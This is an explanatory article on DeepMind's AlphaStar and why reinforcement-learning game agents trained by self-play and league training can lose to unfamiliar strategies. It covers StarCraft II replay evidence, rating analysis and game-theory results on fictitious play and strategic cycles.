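# Why game-playing agents that beat strong humans lose to unfamiliar strategies: AlphaStar and the evidence from StarCraft II and Go

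## StarCraft II, AlphaStar and the record of its games

AlphaStar is a program that plays StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment with a long history in professional esports. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, developed it. In December 2018 an early version won all ten of its games against two professional players. In 2019 a more constrained version reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the game's online ladder, and outranked 99.8% of active players on the European server. Some of its losses look odd for such a strong player. In one, an opponent built gun emplacements beside AlphaStar's base while its workers ran around and died.

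AlphaStar learned the game largely by reinforcement learning: it played an enormous number of games, and a training algorithm adjusted it according to the results. Other agents (programs that choose actions in some environment) trained this way have a similarly mixed record. In the board game Go, they play better than any human but have lost to opponents trained to beat them. The explanation depends a good deal on which situations an agent's training covered, which in turn depends on how the game works.

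### How a game of StarCraft II goes

In StarCraft II, two players compete on a map that neither can see in full. Each starts with a small base and a dozen workers, who gather resources for more workers, an army, and buildings that unlock new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both sides play in real time. A typical game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*), DeepMind's paper on the 2019 AlphaStar system. Each player has to run an economy ("macro" in players' jargon) and control individual units in battle ("micro").

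Each player picks one of three races before the game. The Terran are humans with marines and tanks, the Protoss are a technologically advanced alien species, and the Zerg are swarming creatures. Each race has its own units, buildings and strategies, so professionals usually specialise in one.

Much of the strategy depends on timing. Making a worker uses resources that it earns back over the following minutes, while a soldier earns nothing but can fight at once. Players therefore choose a build order, the sequence in which they make their first workers, buildings and soldiers, based on when they expect the fighting to start. A player who opens a second base early will have more resources later but is weak until then. The natural response is a rush, in which the opponent neglects their own economy to attack as early as possible. If the rush fails, the attacker is usually behind for the rest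 of the game. Attackers may hide a production building, called a proxy, near the opponent's base so that their soldiers have less distance to cover. In a cannon rush, a Protoss player secretly builds cannons, normally a defensive structure, in or beside the opponent's base and advances under their cover.

Harassment means sending a few mobile units to kill workers or draw the enemy army away, without trying to win immediately. The raid can be worthwhile even if all the raiding units die, as long as they kill enough workers first.

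*StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as an environment for reinforcement learning research, explains that fog of war hides every enemy unit outside the view of a player's own units. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) distinguishes two layers of fog. Ground the player has never visited is black, while ground visited earlier is grey and shows only the terrain and the last buildings seen there. Players scout to find out what the opponent is making, but a worker sent to scout gathers nothing while it crosses the map. Scouting can also mislead. In Liu's example, a player sees the opponent produce unit A and answers with unit B, which beats A, but the opponent showed A on purpose and was producing C, which beats B.

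### How such an agent learns

The rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed is its policy. Vinyals and colleagues write AlphaStar's policy as a conditional probability:

π_θ(a_t | s_t, z) = P[a_t | s_t, z]

Here a_t is the action at step t, and s_t is everything the agent has observed and done since the game began. The symbol θ stands for the weights of a neural network, which number 139 million in training and determine how probable each action is in each situation. The letter z stands for a summary of a player's strategy in one human game. It lists the first twenty buildings and units the player made and what the player had over the whole game. The team used z in training to push the agent towards a variety of openings, but the agents played without it in the online games against humans.

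AlphaStar trained in two stages. In the first, supervised learning, the network learned to predict the next human action in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22% of the ladder. In the second, reinforcement learning, the agent played whole games against other agents and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The algorithm shifted the weights so that actions with better-than-expected outcomes became more probable. The human games were essential because the agent would almost never find a workable plan by trial and error alone, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and a result only after thousands of steps.

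The agent can learn to build a detector when something invisible is shooting at it if humans did so in the recordings, or if games in which the agent happened to do so went better. Nobody wrote such a rule into the training procedure, and the agent has no other obvious way to learn it.

An agent that learns from games needs opponents, and it can always play against copies of itself. This is called self-play, and it worked extremely well in chess and Go. Rock-paper-scissors shows what can go wrong with it. The best response to a player is the strategy that scores highest against them. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper. This is still the best response to someone who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, because it wins 40% of rounds, loses 30% and draws 30%. Yet a player who always plays paper loses every round to one who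 always plays scissors. Strategies that beat each other in a circle are called non-transitive, and when a game has them, beating one opponent is little evidence that an agent will beat the next. A player's exploitability is how much more a best response scores against them than the value of the game under perfect play.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's October announcement of the Grandmaster result, describes what can happen when an agent trains on this game by self-play. If the agent prefers rock, its successor learns paper, the next one learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent makes no progress. StarCraft II has similar cycles among its units and its openings. A greedy economic start can lose to a rush, a rush to a careful defence, and a careful defence to a greedy start that it doesn't attack.

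DeepMind trained AlphaStar against a league, a pool of current and frozen past agents. This kind of reinforcement learning still aims at a best response to the mixture of opponents the agent meets in training. A strategy, or a variant of one, is unfamiliar if the agent met it rarely or never in that mixture. The agent may cope with it by generalising from similar cases, but no training result guarantees that it will.

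### The versions of AlphaStar

Several quite different agents have carried the name, and a result for one of them is weak evidence about another.

| Version | Games against humans | Race | View of the map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 agents | 12 and 19 December 2018 | Protoss against Protoss, one map | Everything outside the fog at once | 5–0 against TLO, 5–0 against MaNa |
| Camera prototype | 24 January 2019 | Protoss against Protoss | Movable camera | 0–1 against MaNa |
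| AlphaStar Supervised | Online, 2019 | One agent per race | Movable camera | Average rating 3,699, above 84% of players |
| AlphaStar Mid (27 days of league training) | Online, 2019 | One agent per race | Movable camera | Top 0.5% |
| AlphaStar Final (44 days of league training) | Online, 2019 | One agent per race | Movable camera | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835; above 99.8% |

In December 2018, AlphaStar played Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, both of the professional team Team Liquid. DeepMind kept the results private until a livestream from London the following month, which showed ten recorded games, all won by AlphaStar (Synced, 2019). TLO plays Zerg professionally but had to play Protoss. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement, rates his Protoss at Grandmaster level and ranks MaNa, a Protoss specialist, among the ten strongest Protoss players in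 the world. The match against MaNa is therefore the stronger evidence.

Neither man played the same agent twice. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) counts eleven agents, including the camera prototype, over the eleven games. A player who found a weakness in an agent therefore had no later game against it in which to use what he had learned.

These first agents read the game through what DeepMind calls the raw interface, a list of all visible units and their properties. The fog of war still applied to them, but they did not have to move a camera around the map as a human must. For the live game in January, the team trained a prototype that did. MaNa beat this prototype, which had trained for seven days.

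The team worked with professional players and Blizzard staff to set new limits for the *Nature* version. The agent sees full details of enemy units only inside a camera window, and moving the window counts as an action. It can take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. The game's own counter of actions per minute (APM) can count one of these actions, such as ordering a unit to use an ability on a target, as up to three. AlphaStar Final averaged 200 to 259 APM in the online games, depending on the race, while its human opponents averaged 234 to 317.

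AlphaStar's reaction time has two parts. Network delay and computation add about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action. The agent also chooses in advance when it will next observe the game, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds, so it can react late to unexpected events.

### What the ratings mean

AlphaStar played its ranked games on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which pairs players of similar strength. Vinyals and colleagues entered it under anonymous accounts. Its opponents had opted in to the experiment but did not know when they were playing AlphaStar. With each race, Supervised played 30 games, Mid played 60 and Final played 30. The team stopped testing Mid after its accounts were no longer anonymous, although its rating was still rising.

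A match-making rating (MMR) is a number from which one can work out the chance that one player beats another. In the model that the team took from Blizzard, a player rated r beats a player rated r_i with probability of approximately

Φ((r − r_i) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives about 57%, and a lead of 568 gives 84%. The team found the rating for each AlphaStar Final agent that made its 30 results most likely. As a check on the method they ran it on TLO's latest 200 games and got 6,334, where Battle.net itself reported 6,336.

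Under the rating formula, the Protoss agent would be expected to win about 46% of games against TLO, the Terran agent 31% and the Zerg agent 19%. These figures are rough, because 30 games give only a loose estimate of a rating and a player's rating doesn't measure strength in particular match-ups. Still, they put the Final agents at or below the level of a professional whom the earlier agents had beaten 5–0, when he wasn't playing his main race and the conditions were easier for the machine.

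Vinyals and colleagues chose blind games against anonymous opponents to estimate AlphaStar's strength under roughly stable conditions, and they write that this does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. A rating averages over whatever the opponents happened to try, so a tactic that beats AlphaStar nine times in ten would barely lower its rating if only one opponent in fifty used it.

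### In what sense AlphaStar was superhuman

People have used "superhuman" to mean either that a program beats the best humans or that it does things human hands physically can't. AlphaStar's versions rate differently under these two meanings.

The December 2018 agents could act at superhuman speed in battle. DeepMind noted that they averaged about 280 actions per minute (APM), fewer than either professional, and concluded that they had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Korzekwa found that MaNa's bursts came early in the game and consisted mostly of switching between groups of units without giving new orders, whereas AlphaStar's came in battle, when each action counted. He measured five-second peaks in the MaNa games and in 15 recorded games between professionals. He could not confidently find any human above 400 to 450 APM in combat without such padding, while AlphaStar's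 peak was never much below 500 in its wins over MaNa. He thinks speed probably decided the match, but admits that he is not an expert player and that he used his own judgement to separate combat actions from the rest. The agents beat one of the world's better Protoss players on a single map in a single match-up, which was new for an AI system but falls short of beating the best players at the whole game.

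The camera prototype lost the only public game it played, so nobody has grounds to call its results superhuman.

AlphaStar Final's results fell short of superhuman. Grandmaster is a league for the top 200 players in a region. The team places Final on average within the top 0.15% of about 90,000 ranked Europeans, which leaves about 135 people above it on that server alone. Rock Paper Shotgun, a games magazine that interviewed the developers, reported that the agent could not beat the very best players. Dave Churchill, a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland who works on StarCraft programs, called it the strongest StarCraft AI to date but said in a news report by Garisto (2019) that it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". He told Smithsonian Magazine that the professionals it had beaten were like benchwarmers in the NBA.

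People disagree about whether AlphaStar Final had a mechanical advantage over its human opponents. TLO, who advised the team and is an author of the *Nature* paper, wrote that its control was excellent but did not feel superhuman, and that it did not always catch everything when he attacked in several places at once. Liu objects that the agent keeps a large advantage despite the limits placed on it, because it can select its own units anywhere on the map and never misclicks or loses time moving a mouse. By his calculation, the Protoss agent made about 124 effective actions a minute, as the game counts them, excluding camera movements, against 78 for its opponents. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge the freer selection of units but say that the agent does not seem to use it in practice. In a simplified training experiment, they also found that raising the cap on actions made the agent slightly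 worse, perhaps because it then learned finer unit control at the expense of varied strategies. None of this settles how much of Final's rating comes from precise control. Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, reported what he took to be the rough consensus at the time, that AlphaStar had clear gaps in game knowledge but made up for them with very good mechanics.

If that is right, it affects how the losses should be interpreted. Superior unit control can let an agent survive positions that its strategic choices should have lost, so its strategic weaknesses show only when an opponent finds a way to win that good control cannot stop.

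*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) recounts how DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one in March 2016 and the champion Ke Jie in 2017. Unlike StarCraft II, Go has no hidden information and doesn't reward fast clicking, so AlphaGo won by choosing better moves. A defeat of such a program is therefore more surprising than a loss by AlphaStar Final to a Grandmaster, which can always be explained by the human being the better player.

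### The replays and Liu's reading of them

StarCraft II can save any game as a replay, a file of each player's commands from which the game software rebuilds the whole match. DeepMind released replays of AlphaStar's eleven games against TLO and MaNa. With the *Nature* paper, it also released replays of all of AlphaStar's ranked online games: 90 for Supervised, 180 for Mid and 90 for Final. In the summer of 2019, players also shared replays of games in which they believed they had faced AlphaStar. These are useful too, though the identifications rest on habits such as never using the keyboard shortcuts for groups of units.

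Liu's study is the fullest public account of the 90 Final games. For each game, he lists the opponent's race and league, the result, the agent's opening, whether it scouted, and both sides' action counts, then briefly describes the game and often comments on it. He does not total the results, so AlphaStar's wins and losses below are counted from his tables.

| Agent | Against Grandmasters | Against Masters | Against unranked players | All games |
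|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 11–3 | 14–1 | 0–1 | 25–5 |
| Terran | 5–10 | 13–1 | 0–1 | 18–12 |
| Zerg | 7–6 | 11–5 | 0–1 | 18–12 |
| Total | 23–19 | 38–7 | 0–3 | 61–29 |

Master is the league just below Grandmaster. Unranked players are those without a current league place, and Liu judged at least two of the three to be of Grandmaster strength. One of the Protoss wins is not evidence of skill, because the opponent quit a second after the start. Liu thought several other opponents gave up when they could have played on. One of the Terran agent's losses was to a Zerg player whom Liu calls "Sierra, the world's top player so far". This is presumably Serral, whom Korzekwa names as the top player of the period.

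Twenty-nine losses do not by themselves show a weakness to unfamiliar strategies. The ladder matches players of similar strength, so anyone who plays there loses often. AlphaStar's results also roughly fit what its rating would predict, with slightly more wins than losses against Grandmasters and many more against Masters. Vinyals and colleagues compared its results with the rating model and found that its win rate varied with the rating gap much as it does for human players rated above 6,000. If much weaker players had regularly beaten it with tricks, its win rate against them should have fallen below the model's prediction. But the test covered only 90 games, against opponents who did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so it could detect only a very common trick. Evidence of a specific weakness has to come from how AlphaStar lost, which means relying on Liu's descriptions or watching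 the replays.

Liu wrote those descriptions to present problems with AlphaStar and to argue that its achievement "should not be overestimated", partly because he feared that people would think StarCraft II solved and stop working on it. He is the sole author, reports no second reader who coded the games independently, and gives no criteria for deciding that the agent "scouted" or "didn't know" how to respond. Some remarks are matters of taste, as when he calls a Grandmaster opponent "rather amateur". He also makes slips, such as a comment on the fourth Terran game that describes AlphaStar's Disruptors, which are Protoss units, and repeats word for word the comment on the fourth Protoss game.

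Some parts of his tables are more reliable than others. Results, leagues and action counts come from the files, so anyone can check them. What a player built, and where, is visible on screen, so a description such as "Cannon Rush at the AS's sub-base" is probably reliable even from a single observer. His explanations, for instance that the agent lacks reasoning or has no plan B, go beyond what a replay shows, which is only the agent's commands and their effects. The same failure could come from a gap in training, the limited camera, or a reasonable gamble that went badly.

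The later journal version, *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, adds experiments on a scaled-down reproduction of the system and says it is the first analysis of the replays. It lists much the same limitations, in strategic view, reasoning, scouting, changes of tactics and planning, but it continues the same project and so is not an independent check. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) is somewhat more independent. It compares AlphaStar's play with that of its own agent, which is built on a language model. It also describes AlphaStar overlooking a coming attack by Oracles, which are flying Protoss raiders, and keeping to fixed mixtures of units when the situation had changed. But it uses only a handful of examples, picked to show its own agent's strengths, so its agreement with Liu is suggestive at most.

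## How training against past opponents leaves some strategies unpractised

An agent that learns from games improves in the situations that come up in those games, and these depend on what the agent tries and whom it plays. DeepMind used human games to make AlphaStar try a wider range of things, and built the league to give it more varied opponents. Both measures made the agent stronger, but both have gaps that follow fairly directly from how they work.

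### Learning from human games

In the supervised stage, Vinyals and colleagues trained one network for each race to predict what humans did in the 971,000 recorded games. Each network also received z, the summary of the player's strategy, but the team blanked it out 10% of the time so the network would learn to play without it. The team then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, this raised the win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" bot from 87% to 96%.

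The resulting networks could build every unit in the game and played quite differently from one game to the next. This breadth helps against unfamiliar strategies. If ladder players rush, the training games include rushes from both sides, and the network learns something about how to carry one out and how to defend against it. But imitation copies how often people did something, regardless of how well it worked. A tactic that appears in one game in a thousand stays about that rare, and the network's defence against it copies whatever the few players who faced it did.

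DeepMind kept using human games in the reinforcement learning stage. Main agents, which it meant to field against humans, received extra reward for following a z drawn at random from those games. One part of the reward depended on how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn the agent's build order into the one in z. Another depended on how many entries differed between the agent's record of what it made over the whole game and the record in z. Each type of reward was active with a probability of 25%. In some games, then, the agent earned reward for, say, opening with early flying units, even if another strategy would have won more often. In other games it chose its own strategy. Because z came from human games, the reward could only encourage strategies that somebody in the dataset had played. Each z also covers only what a player made, not how they scouted or moved their army.

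The agent also paid a penalty for departing from human play. Throughout training, the algorithm compared the agent's action probabilities with those of the supervised network, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

The penalty is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same and grows the more they differ. Training therefore favours a new habit only if it helps the agent win enough extra games to outweigh the penalty.

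Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed, in short training runs on one map with Protoss on both sides. On their internal rating scale, a bot that does nothing has 0 and the game's "Very Easy" bot has 418. An agent that learned without any human data reached 149, and the supervised network alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning that started from a supervised network reached 1,020, adding the penalty brought it to 1,400, and adding z brought it to 1,540. Most of the improvement over imitation therefore came after adding the penalty and z, which kept pulling the agent back towards human play. However, many of the test opponents played strategies that the team had picked from human games, so the test may undervalue strategies an agent found on its own.

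### Why random exploration rarely finds a long plan

Reinforcement learning can make an action more probable only after the agent has tried it and seen a result. This is a problem for plans that work only when complete. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few flying units and handles them clumsily, it does worse than before, so training pushes it back to ground units. It would discover that flying units are good only if it happened to put up the right buildings, make the units and use them well, all in one game. If the plan takes ten unusual decisions and the agent makes each with a probability of one in ten, it will complete the plan about once in ten billion games, and it must still win that game for training to favour the plan.

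DeepMind describes a self-reinforcing process in which an agent that learns only from wins concentrates on the strategies that are easier to improve. It practises the others less, so they look worse and worse, and it eventually drops them even if they were sound.

When an agent trains against copies of itself or similar agents, a strategy it stops using also disappears from its opponents' play. If no agent in the pool can attack well with flying units, none needs a good defence against them. Failing to explore a strategy therefore also leaves the agent unpractised at defending against it, and a human opponent will test that defence.

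Human data solves much of this problem for strategies that humans play. An agent that starts by imitating humans has already learned the steps of many long plans, and z makes it repeat them even when they are losing. For strategies that humans don't play, the data helps less and may even hinder. The agent incurs a penalty as soon as it departs from human play, but it gets a reward only at the end of the game, and only if the whole plan works. AlphaStar still did more than copy humans. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player who advised the team, called its play "unimaginably unusual". Its training seems to have explored fairly widely around human play, but nobody has measured how far.

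### Why plain self-play can go round in circles

Self-play repeatedly replaces an agent with one that beats it. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, state the assumption behind this: if each new version beats the last one, it also beats all the versions before. That holds in a transitive game, where each agent v has a rating f(v) and its expected result against w is the difference

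φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Here the best agent is the same whichever opponent it trains against. A much weaker opponent is still a bad choice in practice, because an agent that wins every game learns almost nothing from them. Self-play avoids this problem by supplying an opponent of equal strength.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of a broad class (two players, symmetric, one player's gain being the other's loss) is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. Their simplest example is the disc game, in which agents are points on a disc and

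φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Each agent beats those up to half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those up to half a turn clockwise. Self-play in this game moves clockwise forever. Each version beats the one before but is no better on average than any other.

In StarCraft II, learning to control units better helps against nearly everyone, while switching to another opening helps against some opponents and hurts against others. An agent training by self-play can therefore gain rating steadily while forgetting how to deal with openings that its current copy doesn't use. AlphaStar learns with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the network directly to raise expected reward. According to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), such methods generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in plain self-play rather than settle on an equilibrium.

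### Averaging over past opponents

One remedy is fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown introduced in 1951. In each round, each player chooses the best response to the mixture of moves the opponent has made so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that, in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

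*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows that when two players follow this process in rock-paper-scissors, both choose rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on in longer and longer runs. After 900 rounds, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The best response to that mixture gains only about 0.02 points a round, so the mixture is hard to exploit. But each player then chooses rock 61 times in a row, and an opponent who predicted this would win all 61 rounds by playing paper.

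Robinson's theorem applies to the average of all versions, not to the latest one. Fictitious self-play applies this idea to learning agents by training each new version against a uniform mixture of all earlier ones. The agents that played online in 2019 were the latest versions of the three main agents, each playing alone rather than in a mixture with earlier versions. A network can mix several openings, so the latest version need not be as predictable as the player with the 61 rocks, but the theorem does not cover it. The agents of December 2018 were a little closer to the theory, since DeepMind drew them from the equilibrium mixture of that earlier league.

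Even the average may take very long to converge. The mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, so that halving it takes four times as many rounds. Wang disproved this with a ten-move game in which halving takes eight times as many. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that there is no limit to how slow convergence can be. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves in which the distance shrinks like t^(−1/k). With 76 moves, halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. They designed these games to converge slowly, and nobody has shown that StarCraft II resembles them, but a guarantee of eventual convergence is still weak evidence that 44 days of training brought an agent close to equilibrium.

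The theorem also assumes that each player finds the exact best response among all possible moves. A network that learns StarCraft II by trial and error finds a good response among the strategies it can reach, so exploration is again a problem.

### Choosing harder opponents more often

DeepMind found that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents. One reason is that a uniform choice among past versions wastes games on opponents the agent beats nearly every time. Vinyals and colleagues replaced it with prioritised fictitious self-play, in which learning agent A meets frozen opponent B with probability

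f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

where C runs over all candidates in the pool and f is a weighting function. The league keeps updating its estimates of these win rates. For an agent with win rate x against an opponent, the usual weighting is

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

which favours opponents who beat the agent, and does so more strongly the larger p is. The alternative is

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

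which favours opponents of about equal strength. The team used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, since an agent that loses every game learns as little as one that wins them all. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source reimplementation of the league, uses p = 2 for the first weighting.

If an agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three frozen opponents in a league, their weights with p = 2 are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing each weight by the total, 0.90, gives shares of about 1%, 28% and 71%.

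| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Share if uniform | Share with (1 − x)² | Share with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| Second | 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| Third | 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |
| A strategy no league member plays | unknown | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The method is very good at making the agent deal with a weakness once a league member exploits it. Suppose a main agent wins 95% of its games against each of 899 past players, but only 20% against one other that has found a trick. If opponents were chosen uniformly, the agent would meet that player once in 900 games and could ignore the trick with almost no effect on its average win rate. Weighting each opponent by (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against it, raises that player's share to about 22% of games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's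 worst result against the league, whereas fictitious self-play maximises its average result. The method has spread to other fields, for instance to *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

No choice of f can help with the last row of the table, because the formula can only select opponents that are already in the pool.

The weighting also reduces practice against strategies in the pool that an agent already beats. DeepMind reports that in the Protoss-only league that produced the December 2018 agents, very quick rushes with cannons or Dark Templars (Protoss fighters that are invisible without a detector) were popular early on, and the agents discarded them as training progressed. Under the later weighting, an agent that beats such an old rusher 99% of the time would meet it 2,500 times less often than an opponent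 it beats half the time. This is reasonable as long as the defence holds up. If the agent forgets the defence, its measured win rate falls and it meets the rusher more often, so the league does guard against forgetting. But these games test the defence only against that frozen player's version of the rush, with its particular timing and cannon placement, not against a human who rushes differently.

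The league also rates each player as a whole, even though a player may use several strategies. A frozen agent might rush in 5% of its games and win all of those, but lose every other game. The main agent's win rate against it would be 95%, so this opponent would get a hundredth of the weight of an evenly matched one, even though its rush always beats the main agent.

### Main agents and exploiters

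A pool containing only past versions of agents that try to beat everyone would lack players who are very good at one thing and bad at the rest. DeepMind compares this to a person practising with friends. A useful friend plays whatever exposes that person's flaws, rather than trying to become the best player. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained twelve agents at once, and only the three main agents (one per race) had to be good all-round players.

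| Agent | Opponents in training | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the supervised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (one per race) | 35% self-play; 50% prioritised choice among all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter (one per race) | The current main agents; half the time, if it wins less than 20% of games, their past versions | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Each time a copy joins |
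| League exploiter (two per race) | Prioritised choice among all past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time when a copy joins |

The main exploiter searches for weaknesses in the three current main agents. It usually plays against them, but when it keeps losing, it plays against their earlier, weaker versions so that it has something to learn from. The league exploiter searches for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither exploiter has to be hard to beat itself, since its purpose is to expose weaknesses in other agents. Once a copy of an exploiter joins the league, it no longer changes, and the main agents can practise against it.

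If there are no forgotten players or strong exploiters, the main agent spends the remaining 15% of its games on self-play. In DI-engine's version, a past main exploiter counts as strong only if it beats the main agent in more than 70% of games. An exploiter that wins 60% doesn't qualify, but the main agent still plays it regularly in the prioritised half of its games, where it has a weight of 0.36 when p is 2.

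This is a much more varied mix of opponents than similar projects used. OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Yin and colleagues consider league training very useful but heuristic. Its percentages and thresholds worked in practice but were not derived from a theorem.

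We can estimate how thoroughly the exploiters searched from the figures in the *Nature* paper. Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, so a main exploiter had about 22 hours, or 4 billion steps, to find a weakness before it started again from the supervised network. Over 44 days, this comes to about fifty attempts per race, or more if some succeeded early.

The resets made sense because an exploiter that has found one trick tends to keep refining it, while one that starts again may find another. But each attempt started from the same imitation of human play. Fifty such attempts could probably find a weakness to something that humans do, or nearly do, but they could easily miss one that takes a long, precise plan far from human habits, or more than a day of learning, to exploit.

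The main agent may also fail to remove a weakness that an exploiter has found, because it has to learn a defence that works beyond the exact games the exploiter plays. If moving one unit to a certain spot beats the frozen exploiter, the main agent can learn to do just that, and its win rate against the exploiter will rise as it would if it had learned a general defence. The next main exploiter may find a variation that beats this narrow defence, or it may develop a different attack.

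### Cycles in the league and the spinning top

By the end of training, the league contained almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues estimated how often each player beat each of the others, then counted the trios that form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each player beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that involve at least one exploiter and about 200 with only main agents.

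Part of this difference arises because most players in the league were copies of exploiters, which left fewer possible trios of main agents. The 900 players form about 121 million possible trios, so roughly one in 40 was a cycle. Each of the three main agents was copied every 2 billion steps, which at the learner's speed gives about 285 copies and 3.8 million possible trios. Two hundred cycles would then be about one trio in 19,000. By this rougher but fairer comparison, cycles were still hundreds of times rarer among main agents.

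The main agents mostly improved steadily, with new versions beating both old ones and past exploiters. This is good evidence that the league prevented the cycling that troubles plain self-play. The exploiters did cycle, which shows that StarCraft II has many specialised strategies that beat some strong players and lose to others. The main agents did well against the specialists in the matrix, but it covers only those that the league produced.

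Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer a reason to think the missing specialists might matter less as agents get stronger. They propose that games people enjoy playing have a common shape when their strategies are arranged from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, with the width at each height showing how many strategies beat one another in circles. The shape is narrow at the very bottom, where a few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where an enormous number of styles counter each other. It narrows again towards the top, since the best players win mostly through skill and less through having the right style for the opponent.

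Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle is very wide by constructing strategies that start the game by signalling a number to each other through harmless moves. Each strategy then looks up in a fixed table whether to win or lose against the number it has read. The table can set any pattern of wins and losses, including a gigantic cycle. In Go, the players can signal by placing stones on their own halves of the board, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play like this, but the construction shows that training can't realistically cover every cycle in a game and has to deal with those near the agent's own level.

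"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested the hypothesis of a narrow top on small games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The study sampled about 1,000 players for each game, mostly search programs of varying depth, and found the expected shape. It also simulated learning with pools of different sizes. Training with small pools kept cycling through the same strategies, but in most of the games it reached the best strategies once the pool was large enough.

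A theorem in the same paper gives a condition on the training pool for steady progress, based on dividing a game's strategies into clusters. The first cluster contains every strategy that has a share in the game's equilibrium mixture. The second contains every strategy in the equilibrium mixture of the game that remains when the first cluster is removed, and so on until no strategies are left. If the pool contains every member of some cluster, any new agent that beats every agent in the pool must belong to a stronger cluster. This is because a cluster, played in its equilibrium mixture, at least draws on average against every strategy in the clusters below it, so no strategy from those clusters can beat all its members.

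Czarnecki and colleagues see AlphaStar's exploiters as an attempt at this coverage. They add that imitating humans starts the agents at a fairly high level of skill, where there should be fewer styles to cover. If so, even a league of 900 agents might cover a large share of those styles, although the game has an astronomical number of strategies.

Two things weaken this argument for AlphaStar. First, Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in StarCraft II only by analysing AlphaStar's own league, and they warn that it describes the geometry AlphaStar induced, not necessarily that of the game itself. For instance, the weak players at the bottom look as if they were trying to lose, because every later agent trained to beat them. Second, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster but stayed below the best humans, so even if the top of StarCraft II is narrow, AlphaStar had not reached it and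 should still have had many styles to deal with. In Go, results from 3×3 and 4×4 boards are weak evidence about the full game, in which programs stronger than any human have lost to opponents trained against them.

### What the league can guarantee

Write μ(B) for the share of main agent A's games that it plays against league member B. Leaving aside the rewards and penalties based on human play, training tries to maximise

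Σ_B μ(B) · P[A beats B]

A strategy that no member plays does not appear in this sum. Two versions of AlphaStar that differ only in how they would respond to that strategy get the same score, so training does not favour the one with the better response.

If AlphaStar beats each of the league's 900 players at least 70% of the time, then 70% is the lowest its win rate can be against any of them. Its worst win rate against all possible strategies is either the same as its worst against the league or lower, and the league results can't show how much lower. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is simply the better strategy. Likewise, an agent that looks permanently beaten may belong to a cycle whose other members have not been found yet, and no finite set of players can rule this out without further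 assumptions about the game.

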